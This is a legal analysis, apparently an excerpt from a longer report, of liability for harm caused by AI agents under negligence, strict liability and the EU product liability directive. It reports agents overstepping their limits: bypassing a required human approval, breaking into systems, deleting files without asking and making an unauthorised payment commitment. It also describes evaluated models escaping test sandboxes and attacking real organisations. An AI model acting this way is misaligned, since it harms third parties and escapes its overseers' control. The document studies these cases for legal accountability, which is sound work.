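To get around this problem, some members of IMDA's group suggested that because everyone knows agents behave in unexpected ways, their unpredictability is itself foreseeable, and people who build or use them may have accepted the risk. One member's example shows that something like the reasoning in Alice's case had already occurred. An agent needed the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, to approve a software fix. The agent found a way around the approval and tried to release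 the fix.

The objection is that if it is enough to foresee that something unforeseen will happen, then every kind of harm is foreseeable and remoteness no longer excludes anything. The group thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone defined the type of harm.

The argument works better for duty and breach than for remoteness. A company that knows its agent may behave strangely has a good reason to test it and limit its powers, but it doesn't follow that the company should pay for every strange result. *Hughes* offers a more limited version of the argument, because the lamp's known danger was specifically that it could burn people. An agent's known tendency to get round obstacles would similarly make some kinds of harm foreseeable, such as damage to a system that denies it access.

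Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, defends a broad approach for American law. He argues that developers should not escape liability because an agent is unpredictable, since its unpredictability comes partly from their choice of designs that perform well over designs that people can understand. This argument is stronger for some choices than for others. A developer can easily decide whether an agent may delete files without asking, but nobody knows how to make a language model fully predictable without making it less capable.

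Abungu would mainly change how courts decide whether a duty exists. Courts would treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may physically injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, without asking whether anyone could have predicted the particular error. In one of his examples, an agent that controls household devices turns on a stove while the resident sleeps, starting a fire. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote, so the developer would not be liable for an outlandish injury.

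Abungu's proposal would do little for Z, because it covers only personal injury and because foresight at the duty stage was the part of Alice's case on which IMDA's group mostly agreed. The proposal should matter more in American states where a judge can dismiss a claim early because the exact accident was unforeseeable. Z would gain more from Gabriel Weil's suggestion, which Abungu discusses, that courts apply a broad idea of foresight when deciding whether harm is too remote.

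### The "reasonable agent"

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) accepts that general foresight can show that somebody owed a duty, but points out that it doesn't help a court divide fault between several parties. One of its cases nearly fits this report's category. According to a *New York Times* report from March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

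Sponsorship is an ordinary way to get access to a conference, but few people would read a request for meetings as permission to spend that much. Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client sets the goal, the contractor chooses the methods, and the client is generally not liable for those methods. Yao would therefore first consider whether the companies that let the agent make large commitments unchecked were liable. A user who had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts could share the blame.

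Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, with four requirements:

- The agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation first. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
- It must show its sources and how uncertain it is when it gives advice that people may rely on.
- It must check during long tasks that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
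- Whoever controls its records must keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

A judge would find it easier to check for these features than to decide what a developer should have foreseen. Requiring logs also stops a company from benefiting by recording less, since a court could treat a missing log as evidence against whoever should have kept it.

In Alice's case, the first requirement would rule out a break-in while she slept, so she would probably miss the class. Her instruction was much the same and failed, so Y would have to enforce the requirement in software that the model can't override. The requirement would also protect the sister's videos, since deleting them may be irreversible. But it might not prevent the milder version of Alice's case, because each document request looks harmless and the agent might never classify a thousand of them as a high-risk action. Somebody still has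 to anticipate which actions are risky, so the standard reduces the need for foresight but doesn't remove it.

### Strict liability

IMDA's group also considered strict liability, mainly because it could cover harm that occurs even when everyone took care. Under one option, a defined group of companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, would be liable together. A victim could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Because the companies could argue for years over their shares, another option would make one company pay the victim first and recover money from the others later. The choice could depend on a company's finances or how closely it was involved.

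Either option would help Z and its customers, who would not have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, Y's design or Alice's prompt. It would also give the companies a reason to sell agents with narrower powers and better safeguards.

Some members objected that liability could become open-ended and might keep companies out of some markets. Traditional strict liability covers dangerous activities or defective products with fairly clear limits, whereas the harm from an agent may spread widely. Other members worried that users would become careless if someone else always paid, and that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would pay as much as one that didn't. The reply was that careful companies also know that agents are unpredictable and sell them anyway. They should at least have fewer accidents to pay for.

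The group listed several ways to narrow the liability. A legislature could confine it to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, cap the amount, or limit how far down a chain of events it reaches, perhaps to one "hop" or two. Z would presumably be one hop from the agent and its customers two, so a one-hop limit would compensate the cloud company but not the customers whose identities were stolen. A cap would be fairer to them, although each might recover only part of their loss. The group also discussed keeping negligence but presuming some facts in the claimant's favour.

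An older rule imposes liability for things that escape, without proof of carelessness. It comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir's owner had to pay after the water flooded a neighbouring mine. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled such an escape, while others doubted that an agent was dangerous enough for the rule to apply. Since the House of Lords decided *Cambridge Water* (1994), English courts have also required that the kind of damage be foreseeable. Even this form of strict liability would therefore raise the same argument about how to describe Z's loss.

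### The security tests of 2026

Agents had already broken into systems when IMDA's group treated such a break-in as a hypothetical. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test involved hacking, but KQED explained that nobody had told the models to break into another company's servers.

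Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and announced that METR would investigate all four.

In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits, and agents handle that omission badly in other tests.

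The models responded differently when they reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that one target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, and its actions affected 15 outside systems. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise.

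In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September, after a fuller investigation, it judged instead that the models had pursued their task recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

Part of the evidence is that separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same information piece by piece, without what had come before. Anthropic also edited the record of the incident to make the real setting clearer and ran the model again from that point. It usually behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence of a real setting was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added signs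 that nobody had authorised the attack.

Under the definition of a reasonable interpretation, the wording of the instructions supported the models' reading, but the known circumstances increasingly did not. Even with the full records and the ability to rerun its own models, Anthropic reached different conclusions within two months, and a court would usually have less evidence.

The change matters less for Anthropic's own liability than it would if a customer had run the tests on a licensed model. If the models' interpretation was reasonable, the main fault lay in inaccurate instructions and a badly configured test, for which the customer would be to blame. If it was unreasonable, the main fault lay in the models, for which the developer would be to blame. Here, Anthropic both trained the models and wrote the instructions, though it shared responsibility for the set-up with Irregular, the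 firm that built the exercises.

### What companies can foresee now

Courts judge foresight by what a reasonable person could have known at the time of the careless act, and their findings depend on the evidence. Owners of ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. In 1966 the Privy Council found, on different evidence, that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. It held the ship's operators liable this time because the crew had no good reason to take even a small risk by letting oil escape.

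When IMDA's group met between March and May 2026, it was fair to argue that a break-in by a booking agent was an abnormal escalation. A company releasing such an agent in late 2026 would find that much harder to argue, because it would almost certainly have seen the news. Failing to search its own records would also be a poor excuse, because a reasonable company would have started looking once OpenAI and Anthropic had found incidents.

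Y would still have some good points. The models in these tests were supposed to attack computers, while an assistant that books classes has no such instruction. The tested models also ran without some of the safeguards in released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and found that one of its released safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

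However, the type of behaviour Alice's agent showed was on record before anyone had predicted these break-ins. It roughly matches what Anthropic means by recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and Anthropic had published milder examples before the incidents came to light. Anthropic had not tested this particular situation, in which an exercise gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its limits, and it expects that its tests still have other gaps.

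Anthropic has since measured how often its models behave this way. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. But a developer with such figures can't plausibly say that it never imagined a break-in. Alice, by contrast, may have read about the incidents and still reasonably expect an assistant not to commit a crime to get her into a class.

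### The first lawsuits

Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody quite knew who would be liable. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first suit over the Hugging Face break-in on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI already knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that LASST wants court orders rather than damages and relies on California's ban on the autonomy defence.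 OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

LASST is an awkward claimant because it was not the victim of the break-in. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief people about the incident. The computer crime law also requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly", so even with the ban, LASST must prove what OpenAI knew.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of an escape and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

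This describes the risk broadly, as the House of Lords did in *Jolley*. If OpenAI knew that its models might attack outsiders and that its test environment was weak, it wouldn't matter that nobody had predicted an attack on Hugging Face. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. That may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to call future incidents unforeseeable.

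Neither suit is a negligence claim for damages, so neither requires a court to decide whether the harm was too remote. Hugging Face would be the obvious claimant in a negligence suit, but LASST's founder said his group went ahead because Hugging Face had taken no action. Nobody seems to have sued Anthropic over its four incidents.

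## Undiscoverable defects in the European courts

The lawsuits against OpenAI will depend largely on what the company knew about its models. A manufacturer's knowledge matters much less in European product liability law, where the development-risk defence depends on what anybody could have discovered. Courts worked out the defence's limits between 1995 and 2001 in disputes over a water bottle, infected blood and the wording of a British statute. None involved software, but the 2024 directive keeps the same basic test with some changes to its timing, so a court dealing with an AI agent would probably start with these decisions.

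### Why the directive has the defence

Discussion of a European product liability law began around 1969, after the thalidomide disaster. A German company had sold the drug over the counter from 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. According to Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, the company had run no animal or human trials before selling it. But people injured by a product often found it very hard to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, and the reformers wanted to remove that requirement.

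Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traces the reformers' main argument to the American judge Roger Traynor's opinion in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Traynor argued that an injury can ruin the person who suffers it, but the manufacturer can insure against such injuries and add the premium to the price, so that every customer pays a little. Hans-Claudius Taschner, the European Commission official in charge of the draft, adopted this argument.

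Victims need compensation just as much when nobody could have discovered the defect, so their need gives no reason to exempt such defects. The Commission's first draft, in 1976, made manufacturers liable for them. But industry feared a flood of claims and objected most strongly to liability for unknown dangers. An insurer can't easily set a premium for a danger that nobody knows about, and a company that has to carry the risk itself may decide not to sell a new product. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed an exemption for undiscoverable defects.

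After years of disagreement, governments agreed on the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 25 July 1985* (1985), which includes the defence but lets each member state remove it. According to its preamble, some states might think the defence "unduly" restricts consumers' protection. Luxembourg and Finland removed it for all products, and a few other countries removed it for certain products, such as medicines. Wagner describes the defence as one of several concessions industry won in return for accepting strict liability. Others included a €500 deduction from claims for property damage and an option for states to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

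The compromise left open who would compensate a victim when the defence succeeded. A member of the House of Lords asked the British government about this in February 1986, and the minister, Lord Lucas, replied that existing remedies would remain, including a buyer's contractual rights against the seller (Hansard, 1986). Contractual rights are little help to someone who didn't buy the product, such as a hospital patient who receives infected blood, or the sister whose recordings were on somebody else's laptop.

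Manufacturers have seldom benefited from the compromise in court. BusinessEurope, a federation of European employers, found few reported cases in which defendants relied on any of the directive's exemptions, and even fewer in which they won.

### What counts as knowledge

Under the directive, a manufacturer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not make it possible to discover the defect. Britain worded this differently in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which a manufacturer had to show that a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect.

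The Commission thought the British version was too generous and took the United Kingdom to court in 1995. It argued that a company could escape liability by showing that it had taken the standard precautions in its industry and had not been careless, which would turn strict liability back into negligence. The Commission read the directive as requiring the company to show that no one could have discovered the defect.

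In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice largely accepted the Commission's reading. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced knowledge in any field, whatever the usual practice in the manufacturer's own industry. The law presumes that the manufacturer has this knowledge, so its actual ignorance is no excuse. However, the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

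The Commission still lost the case. The United Kingdom agreed that the test was objective and said its Act set the same test. The judges noted that the Act made the manufacturer prove the defence, did not limit the knowledge that counted, and required British courts to interpret it in line with the directive. The Commission could not cite any British decision that had interpreted it otherwise.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, had explained the test in more detail in an opinion that legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reproduces in part. In his view, if a single scientist has warned that a product may be dangerous, the manufacturer can no longer call the danger unforeseeable, even if every other expert disagrees. This test is much stricter than negligence, under which a reasonable company may sometimes follow the majority.

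Tesauro then considered how widely available a warning must have been. He compared a researcher at an American university who publishes a discovery in an international journal in English with an academic in Manchuria who publishes the same discovery in Chinese, in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable because of the Chinese article. The court did not expressly adopt his example, but both sides in a later English case accepted his account as the law.

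Izquierdo Grau points out that translation software and AI now make it difficult for a manufacturer to claim it didn't know about foreign research. An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, mentions search tools such as Semantic Scholar that help people find and understand scientific papers. Any large developer that looked for a Chinese paper about errors by AI agents would probably find one.

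Mr Justice Burton suggested a more useful example in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001), the English case in which both sides had accepted Tesauro's account. He thought a modern equivalent of the Manchuria example might be unpublished research kept inside a company's laboratory. AI developers run many tests whose results they never publish. If Burton was right, one developer's private results would not count against a competitor. They should count against the developer that holds them, since it plainly has access to them, although he did not have to decide this. Unfortunately, on his view, the less the industry publishes, the easier it becomes for each company to use the defence when only its competitors have found a danger.

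### A cracked bottle and two kinds of infected blood

The accessibility test doesn't settle what it means to discover "the defect" when people know that some products will be faulty but can't tell which ones. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and England have each had to decide this question.

On 9 May 1995, the German Federal Supreme Court decided a claim by a person injured by an exploding bottle of mineral water. The bottle had a hairline crack that the factory had missed, despite using the latest technology and carrying out seven different inspections. The court held that the bottle was defective even though finding such a crack was technically impossible, because consumers expect a bottle to be free of even microscopic damage that might make it explode.

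The court also rejected the development-risk defence. The company inspected its bottles seven times, so it knew that bottles could crack, and had only failed to find the crack in this one. Lawyers have taken the decision to mean that the defence never covers manufacturing defects, where a single item turns out worse than the manufacturer intended.

The County Court of Amsterdam reached a different result in *Scholten v The Foundation Sanquin of Blood Supply*, decided on 3 February 1999. Scholten had received blood infected with HIV, even though Dutch blood banks were already screening for the virus. The donor must have been infected so recently that no test could yet detect the virus. Sanquin, the foundation that supplied the blood, put the chance of such an infection at one in a million.

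The court held that the blood was defective because most people did not know about this small risk and were entitled to expect blood to be completely free of HIV. Sanquin had followed the official guidance, but that was irrelevant to whether the blood was defective. Scholten still lost, because the court accepted the development-risk defence. Sanquin knew that an infected donation could occasionally pass the screening, since it had estimated how often this would happen. The result therefore makes sense only if the defence depended on whether anyone could have found the virus in that particular donation.

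In the English case, 114 people claimed compensation after catching hepatitis C from transfusions given since March 1988. Blood services had known since at least the 1970s that transfusions could transmit a form of hepatitis, and thought that 1% to 3% of British blood carried it. The virus went unidentified for years, and a test became available only later. The blood authorities argued that they could not have known which bags were infected and that they had a duty to keep supplying blood to hospitals.

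Burton decided for the claimants. He held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that the doctors who knew of the risk had rarely told their patients. He refused to consider whether the authorities could have prevented the infections when deciding whether the blood was defective, because that would have made liability depend on fault, which the law was designed to avoid.

Burton also rejected the development-risk defence. In his view, the defect was the general risk of hepatitis C infection, and each infected bag was an instance of that known risk. Once accessible information reveals a defect, a producer continues to supply the product at its own risk, even if it can't tell which items are affected. Burton reasoned that the defence exists to protect innovation against unknown dangers, but the authorities wanted it to cover a known one.

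This is hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam decision. It also differs from lawyers' usual reading of the German decision, because Burton thought that even a faulty individual item could qualify for the defence if nobody yet knew about the problem behind it.

The outcome for some claimants depended on how Burton described the defect. In case a higher court disagreed with him, he also found that the authorities could have discovered the infection in individual donations from 1 March 1990. If the defect had been judged by the individual bag, people infected in the two years before that date would presumably have lost. On the day of the judgment, Lister (2001), in *Memo from Charles Lister to Lord Hunt*, warned the minister that the ruling created "a very strict liability regime" with major implications for the health service.

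### Which defect does an AI agent have?

Suppose the sister lives in the EU and sues the company that sells the laptop assistant. She persuades the court that an assistant is defective if it permanently deletes someone's videos without asking. The company replies that nobody could have discovered the defect.

She would describe the defect as a tendency to misread incomplete instructions. By late 2026, several research groups had published papers on this, and one would have been enough for Tesauro. Under Burton's approach, the defence would then be unavailable, because the company sold an agent that would predictably misread some instructions, even though the company could not say which ones.

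The company would describe the defect as this particular misreading, in which an agent told to free up space treats three-year-old family videos as waste. It could admit that agents make mistakes and still say that nobody had reported this one. Sanquin was in a similar position. It knew that some infected donations would get through but could not have identified the one Scholten received.

The case law supports the sister's approach better. The German and English courts both refused the defence to producers that knew about a type of fault but couldn't find the faulty item. Burton also gave the question by far the fullest treatment, after about ten days of argument on the law alone. When he reached his decision, he knew about the Amsterdam one, which came from a low-level court. But none of these judgments binds courts in other countries, and the European Court of Justice did not deal with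 this question in 1997.

The German decision helps her less than it first appears to, because it denies the defence only for manufacturing defects. Every customer receives the same assistant, so a tendency to delete old videos is part of its design rather than a fault in one copy. Burton would have called the assistant a "standard product", meaning one that works as its producer intends. The German rule would therefore not apply, but Burton's rule about known risks would, because he did not limit it to individual faulty items.

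But the sister could also describe the defect too broadly. The blood authorities' own lawyer said that blood inevitably carries some risk of transmitting disease. If that general knowledge had been enough to rule out the defence, the defence could never have covered a new virus, and Burton's remark that a faulty product might qualify for it once would have made no sense. The known defect in his case was more specific: infection with hepatitis C. "Misreads incomplete instructions" is closer to "may transmit disease", because it covers everything from a badly named file to types of damage that nobody has yet seen.

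A better description would be that the agent guesses which files its user no longer wants and permanently deletes them without checking. That is specific enough for a developer to test, and it would cover the sister's recordings whether the agent chose them for their size, age or some other reason.

Even the company's narrow description might not protect it from liability. Under the directive's wording, a defect is discoverable if existing knowledge made it possible to find, even if nobody had found it. Burton's date for the individual bags supports this reading, because he chose March 1990 even though British blood services did not begin screening for hepatitis C until September 1991. In the Amsterdam case, no test could have found the virus in that donation, but the laptop company could have put some old videos on a test machine, told the agent to free up space, and watched what it did.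 If the agent deleted them only once in 10,000 attempts, the company would need to repeat the test many times, but it could automate this.

The company's best reply is that, if this argument were accepted, software companies could hardly ever use the defence. With hindsight, somebody could have designed a test to reveal almost any software error, but nobody can test every instruction that people might type. Yet the EU kept the defence when it extended product liability to software. A court might therefore also consider whether existing knowledge gave anyone a reason to run the test.

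That would leave the defence open for new kinds of error, but no longer for an agent that permanently deletes something on a guess. For example, two agents from different companies might interpret each other's messages in a harmful way that no researcher had studied. The first victim could lose the case, but later victims would win because the first accident had made the problem known. This is roughly what Burton meant by a product qualifying once, and it is hard on the first victim.

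### Does unpredictability count as a known risk?

Izquierdo Grau, writing about a draft of the 2024 directive, thinks AI manufacturers should rarely be able to use the defence. He argues that unpredictability is a risk inherent in any product that incorporates AI, so a manufacturer can't call it unknown. He cites Jean-Sébastien Borghetti and Piotr Machnikowski among the scholars who would make manufacturers bear that risk.

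His main example is an autonomous car, which uses data from its own journeys and those of other cars in the fleet. He says this makes its decisions fairly predictable, so the manufacturer has little excuse for failing to anticipate them. The argument is more persuasive for a car than for an assistant that people can ask to do almost anything. It also fits poorly with his claim about inherent unpredictability, although he draws the same conclusion from both. He would keep the defence mainly for medicines and food.

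The claim about inherent unpredictability is too broad for the same reason as the sister's first description. People know that new drugs can have unexpected side effects, but that general knowledge doesn't make every side effect a known defect. If it did, the defence would be useless for medicines, where Izquierdo Grau wants to keep it. His case is stronger where researchers have documented a particular kind of unexpected behaviour.

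Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, however, predict that the defence will play a key role for learning algorithms in automated vehicles, despite its very high requirements. Izquierdo Grau, who quotes them, replies that they fail to separate the defence from the earlier question of whether the algorithm is defective.

The same confusion could easily arise when an agent fills a gap in its instructions and the company argues that the agent's reading was reasonable. Izquierdo Grau explains that the reasonableness of an AI's decision is no basis for the development-risk defence, which concerns whether anyone could recognise the defect. Reasonableness may be relevant to whether there was a defect at all. If a careful human assistant would also have deleted the videos, the agent may have been as safe as people were entitled to expect, and the company would need no defence. But if the assistant would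 have asked first, the product is defective and its fault is well documented.

Wagner also thinks much of the argument belongs at the earlier stage of deciding whether a product is defective. He regards product liability as a mixture of strict liability and negligence, especially for design defects. To decide whether a design is defective, he would compare the cost of making it safer with the harm this would prevent. He also reads the directive as making manufacturers liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable when they marketed the product. An unforeseeable misreading might then not count as a defect.

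Burton took nearly the opposite view, holding that an unknown danger would not normally stop a product from being defective, although it might give the producer a defence. He thought it illogical to read a generous excuse into the definition of a defect when the directive separately provides a very narrow one. He could have added that, if Wagner's approach were right, Luxembourg and Finland would have achieved little by removing the defence, because manufacturers there could still have argued that unforeseeable dangers in their products were not defects.

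Courts have not settled this disagreement. Wagner reports that the German Federal Supreme Court weighs costs and benefits in design cases and that the English High Court moved in that direction in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), but that France's highest civil court has refused to do so for medicines. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), an elastic strap on a baby's sleeping bag sprang back and its buckle hit the baby's brother in the eye. Lord Justice Chadwick said it was irrelevant whether the producer knew or should have known about the hazard before the accident.

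The sister could probably prove a defect under either approach, because asking before a permanent deletion takes very little effort and the danger is well known. The choice would matter more to the first victim of a new kind of error, who would have to prove under Wagner's approach that the harm was foreseeable. Under Burton's, the company would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is hard when it could have tested the software as often as it liked.

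## The 2024 EU Product Liability Directive applied to an agent

The courts in the bottle and blood cases applied the 1985 directive. Its successor, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), extends the same kind of liability to software. As first printed, the new directive covered products released after 9 December 2026 and the old one covered those released before that date, so neither covered products released that day. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing the new directive's date to 8 December 2026.

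Suppose a company releases its laptop assistant in Germany on 10 December. The laptop's owner, a freelance designer, tells it to "free up space", and it permanently deletes three large folders that nobody has opened for three years. The first holds recordings by the designer's sister and her scans of family photographs. The second holds files the designer made for clients. The third holds the designer's travel photographs, some of which also appear on their business website.

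### The assistant as a product

Under the directive, the assistant is a product whether customers install it, reach it through the cloud or rent it as a service. The directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

Information, however, is not a product under the directive. In *Krone*, the European Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not cover false information, and the new directive keeps that rule. Wagner (2026) explains in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an opinion for the German Bundestag, that a chatbot's maker is therefore not liable under product liability law for grossly wrong medical advice, even if the advice harms someone's health.

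If a chatbot tells the designer that the old videos on the laptop are safe to delete and the designer deletes them, the sister therefore probably has no product liability claim. If an agent reaches the same conclusion and deletes the videos itself, she may have one, because the software caused the damage by running.

The sister can choose between several defendants. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another firm built it. The developer of the language model is also liable if the model is a defective component, and she can demand full compensation from either company. The developer has a defence if it proves that the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the seller had switched off a confirmation step. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer is liable too.

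The designer could not be sued under the directive, because it applies to businesses that make or supply products, not to people who only use them. Volunteers who write free software are also exempt, but a company that built OpenClaw into a paid assistant would be liable for its defects.

### What the sister and the designer could recover

The directive covers only injury to people, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The table uses invented sums for what the two of them lost and assumes that the assistant was defective.

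| Loss | Amount | Recoverable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist's attempt to recover the sister's files | €900 | Yes | Cost of recovering private data |
| Scanning the family photographs again from prints | €600 | Yes | Cost of restoring private data |
| The sister's therapy for depression, which a doctor certified | €1,200 | Yes | Medically recognised psychological harm is personal injury |
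| The sister's distress at losing the recordings for good | €3,000 | Depends on the country | National law decides on non-material losses |
| Redoing the client files | €4,000 | No | Professional data |
| Fees from a client who leaves | €6,000 | No | Results from the loss of professional data |
| Travel photographs that also appear on the business website | €500 | No | Partly professional data |
| Total | €16,200 | €2,700, or €5,700 with distress | |

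The sister should recover at least €2,700, a sixth of the total. The designer recovers nothing.

Compensation for distress is the biggest uncertainty in her claim, because family videos have almost no market value. The directive gives "digital files deleted from a hard drive" as an example of what it covers, but a German claimant whose files are permanently lost may receive little more than the cost of trying to recover them. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Germany's bill leaves compensation for non-material damage to the general principles of its civil law. Those principles normally allow such compensation for injury to a person but not for lost possessions. If the sister could restore the files from a free backup, she would have no material loss.

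Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, that small claims have become a little easier because the €500 deduction from property damage claims no longer applies.

The directive protects data less than objects. If a faulty charger burned the designer's laptop, the charger's maker would have to pay for it even though the designer also used it for work, because the directive excludes objects only if they are used exclusively for work. But to avoid too many lawsuits, it excludes data used even partly for work. Wagner calls the exclusion of business property absurd. After a crash caused by a faulty product, the owner of a private car can claim under the directive, but the owner of a delivery van can't. He would like German law to cover both, but doubts that this would be lawful, because the European Court of Justice struck down a similar French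 rule.

The directive does not cover pure economic loss, so a customer whose agent simply loses money has no claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, under which customers bear the losses their agents cause, but the directive would not change that result.

The designer could still sue for negligence or breach of contract. The company could rely on its terms to limit those claims, but not a claim under the directive. A cap like Cursor's would therefore not limit the sister's claim, or a claim by the designer for purely private files.

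### Is a reasonable reading a defect?

The company owes compensation under the directive only if the assistant was defective. To decide this, the court considers how much safety the public at large may expect, not what the designer or the sister expected. The directive's list of circumstances for the court to consider does not include whether the product made a reasonable decision.

The company would argue that the assistant did what people buy it for. Someone who asks software to free up space expects it to delete files, and can't expect that nobody will ever miss any of them. The directive also distinguishes safety from fitness for use. The company would say that an assistant that deletes the wrong files is annoying but not unsafe, like a vacuum cleaner that sucks up an earring.

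The company could add that the sister has to prove a defect as well as damage. If every harmful decision made an agent defective, proving the damage would be enough. The company would ask the court to imagine a careful human assistant with the same instruction and information, and argue that if that person would have deleted the videos too, the public has no reason to expect better from software. The fact that a rival's assistant asks first would not be decisive, because a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

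The sister would reply that the directive tests the product, not the assistant's decision. Even if "free up space" can fairly mean deleting old videos, the company chose to let the assistant delete them permanently without asking. The company also had to design for foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as mistakes by machine operators who lose concentration. Forgetting to mention a folder is at least as ordinary. The more natural the instruction and the agent's reading of it, the easier it was for the company to anticipate both, so arguing that the reading was natural weakens the company's defence of its design.

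The comparison with a vacuum cleaner also has a weakness. The directive provides compensation for deleted files, so protecting people's data counts as part of safety. The company couldn't rely on a warning that the assistant may misread instructions, because a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong.

The passage that helps her most is recital 32, one of the numbered explanations that come before the directive's articles. Under it, companies that build products that can "develop unexpected behaviour" stay liable for the harm. That wording alone would almost decide the case for her, but the passage is about products that learn after their release, and a recital cannot create a rule that the articles do not contain. The relevant article treats learning as only one circumstance among several. An assistant whose model stays the same between updates does not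 obviously develop new behaviour, even if it surprises people. The recital's reason is that people legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour. That reason applies equally to software that was unpredictable from the start, so a court could still extend the idea to such software.

The sister has the better argument on these facts, because deleting the only copy of something without checking is unreasonable even if the assistant's reading of the words was reasonable. But she could have lost if the assistant had behaved slightly differently.

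| What the assistant did with the videos | Defective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them permanently without asking | Probably | A question would have cost almost nothing |
| Moved them to the recycle bin, which emptied itself after 30 days | Unclear | The designer had a month to notice, but the sister did not know |
| Found an online copy, tested a sample of it and deleted the originals, but the rest of the copy was corrupt | Probably not | It took sensible precautions |
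| Listed the files, warned that deletion was permanent and waited for approval | Probably not | The designer made an informed decision |

If the online copy was corrupt, the assistant acted reasonably throughout, and the sister would probably bear the loss even though liability is strict.

The comparison with a human assistant could also hurt the company. Software can check every file on a laptop against its online copy, which few people would do by hand. The public may therefore be entitled to expect some precautions from an agent that it would not expect from a person.

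### Getting and using the evidence

The sister starts without the company's test results or the assistant's design documents. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the directive lets her ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the company may have to compile its data into a new document. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. The company only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, so if the record of the deletion exists only on the laptop, she has to get it from the designer.

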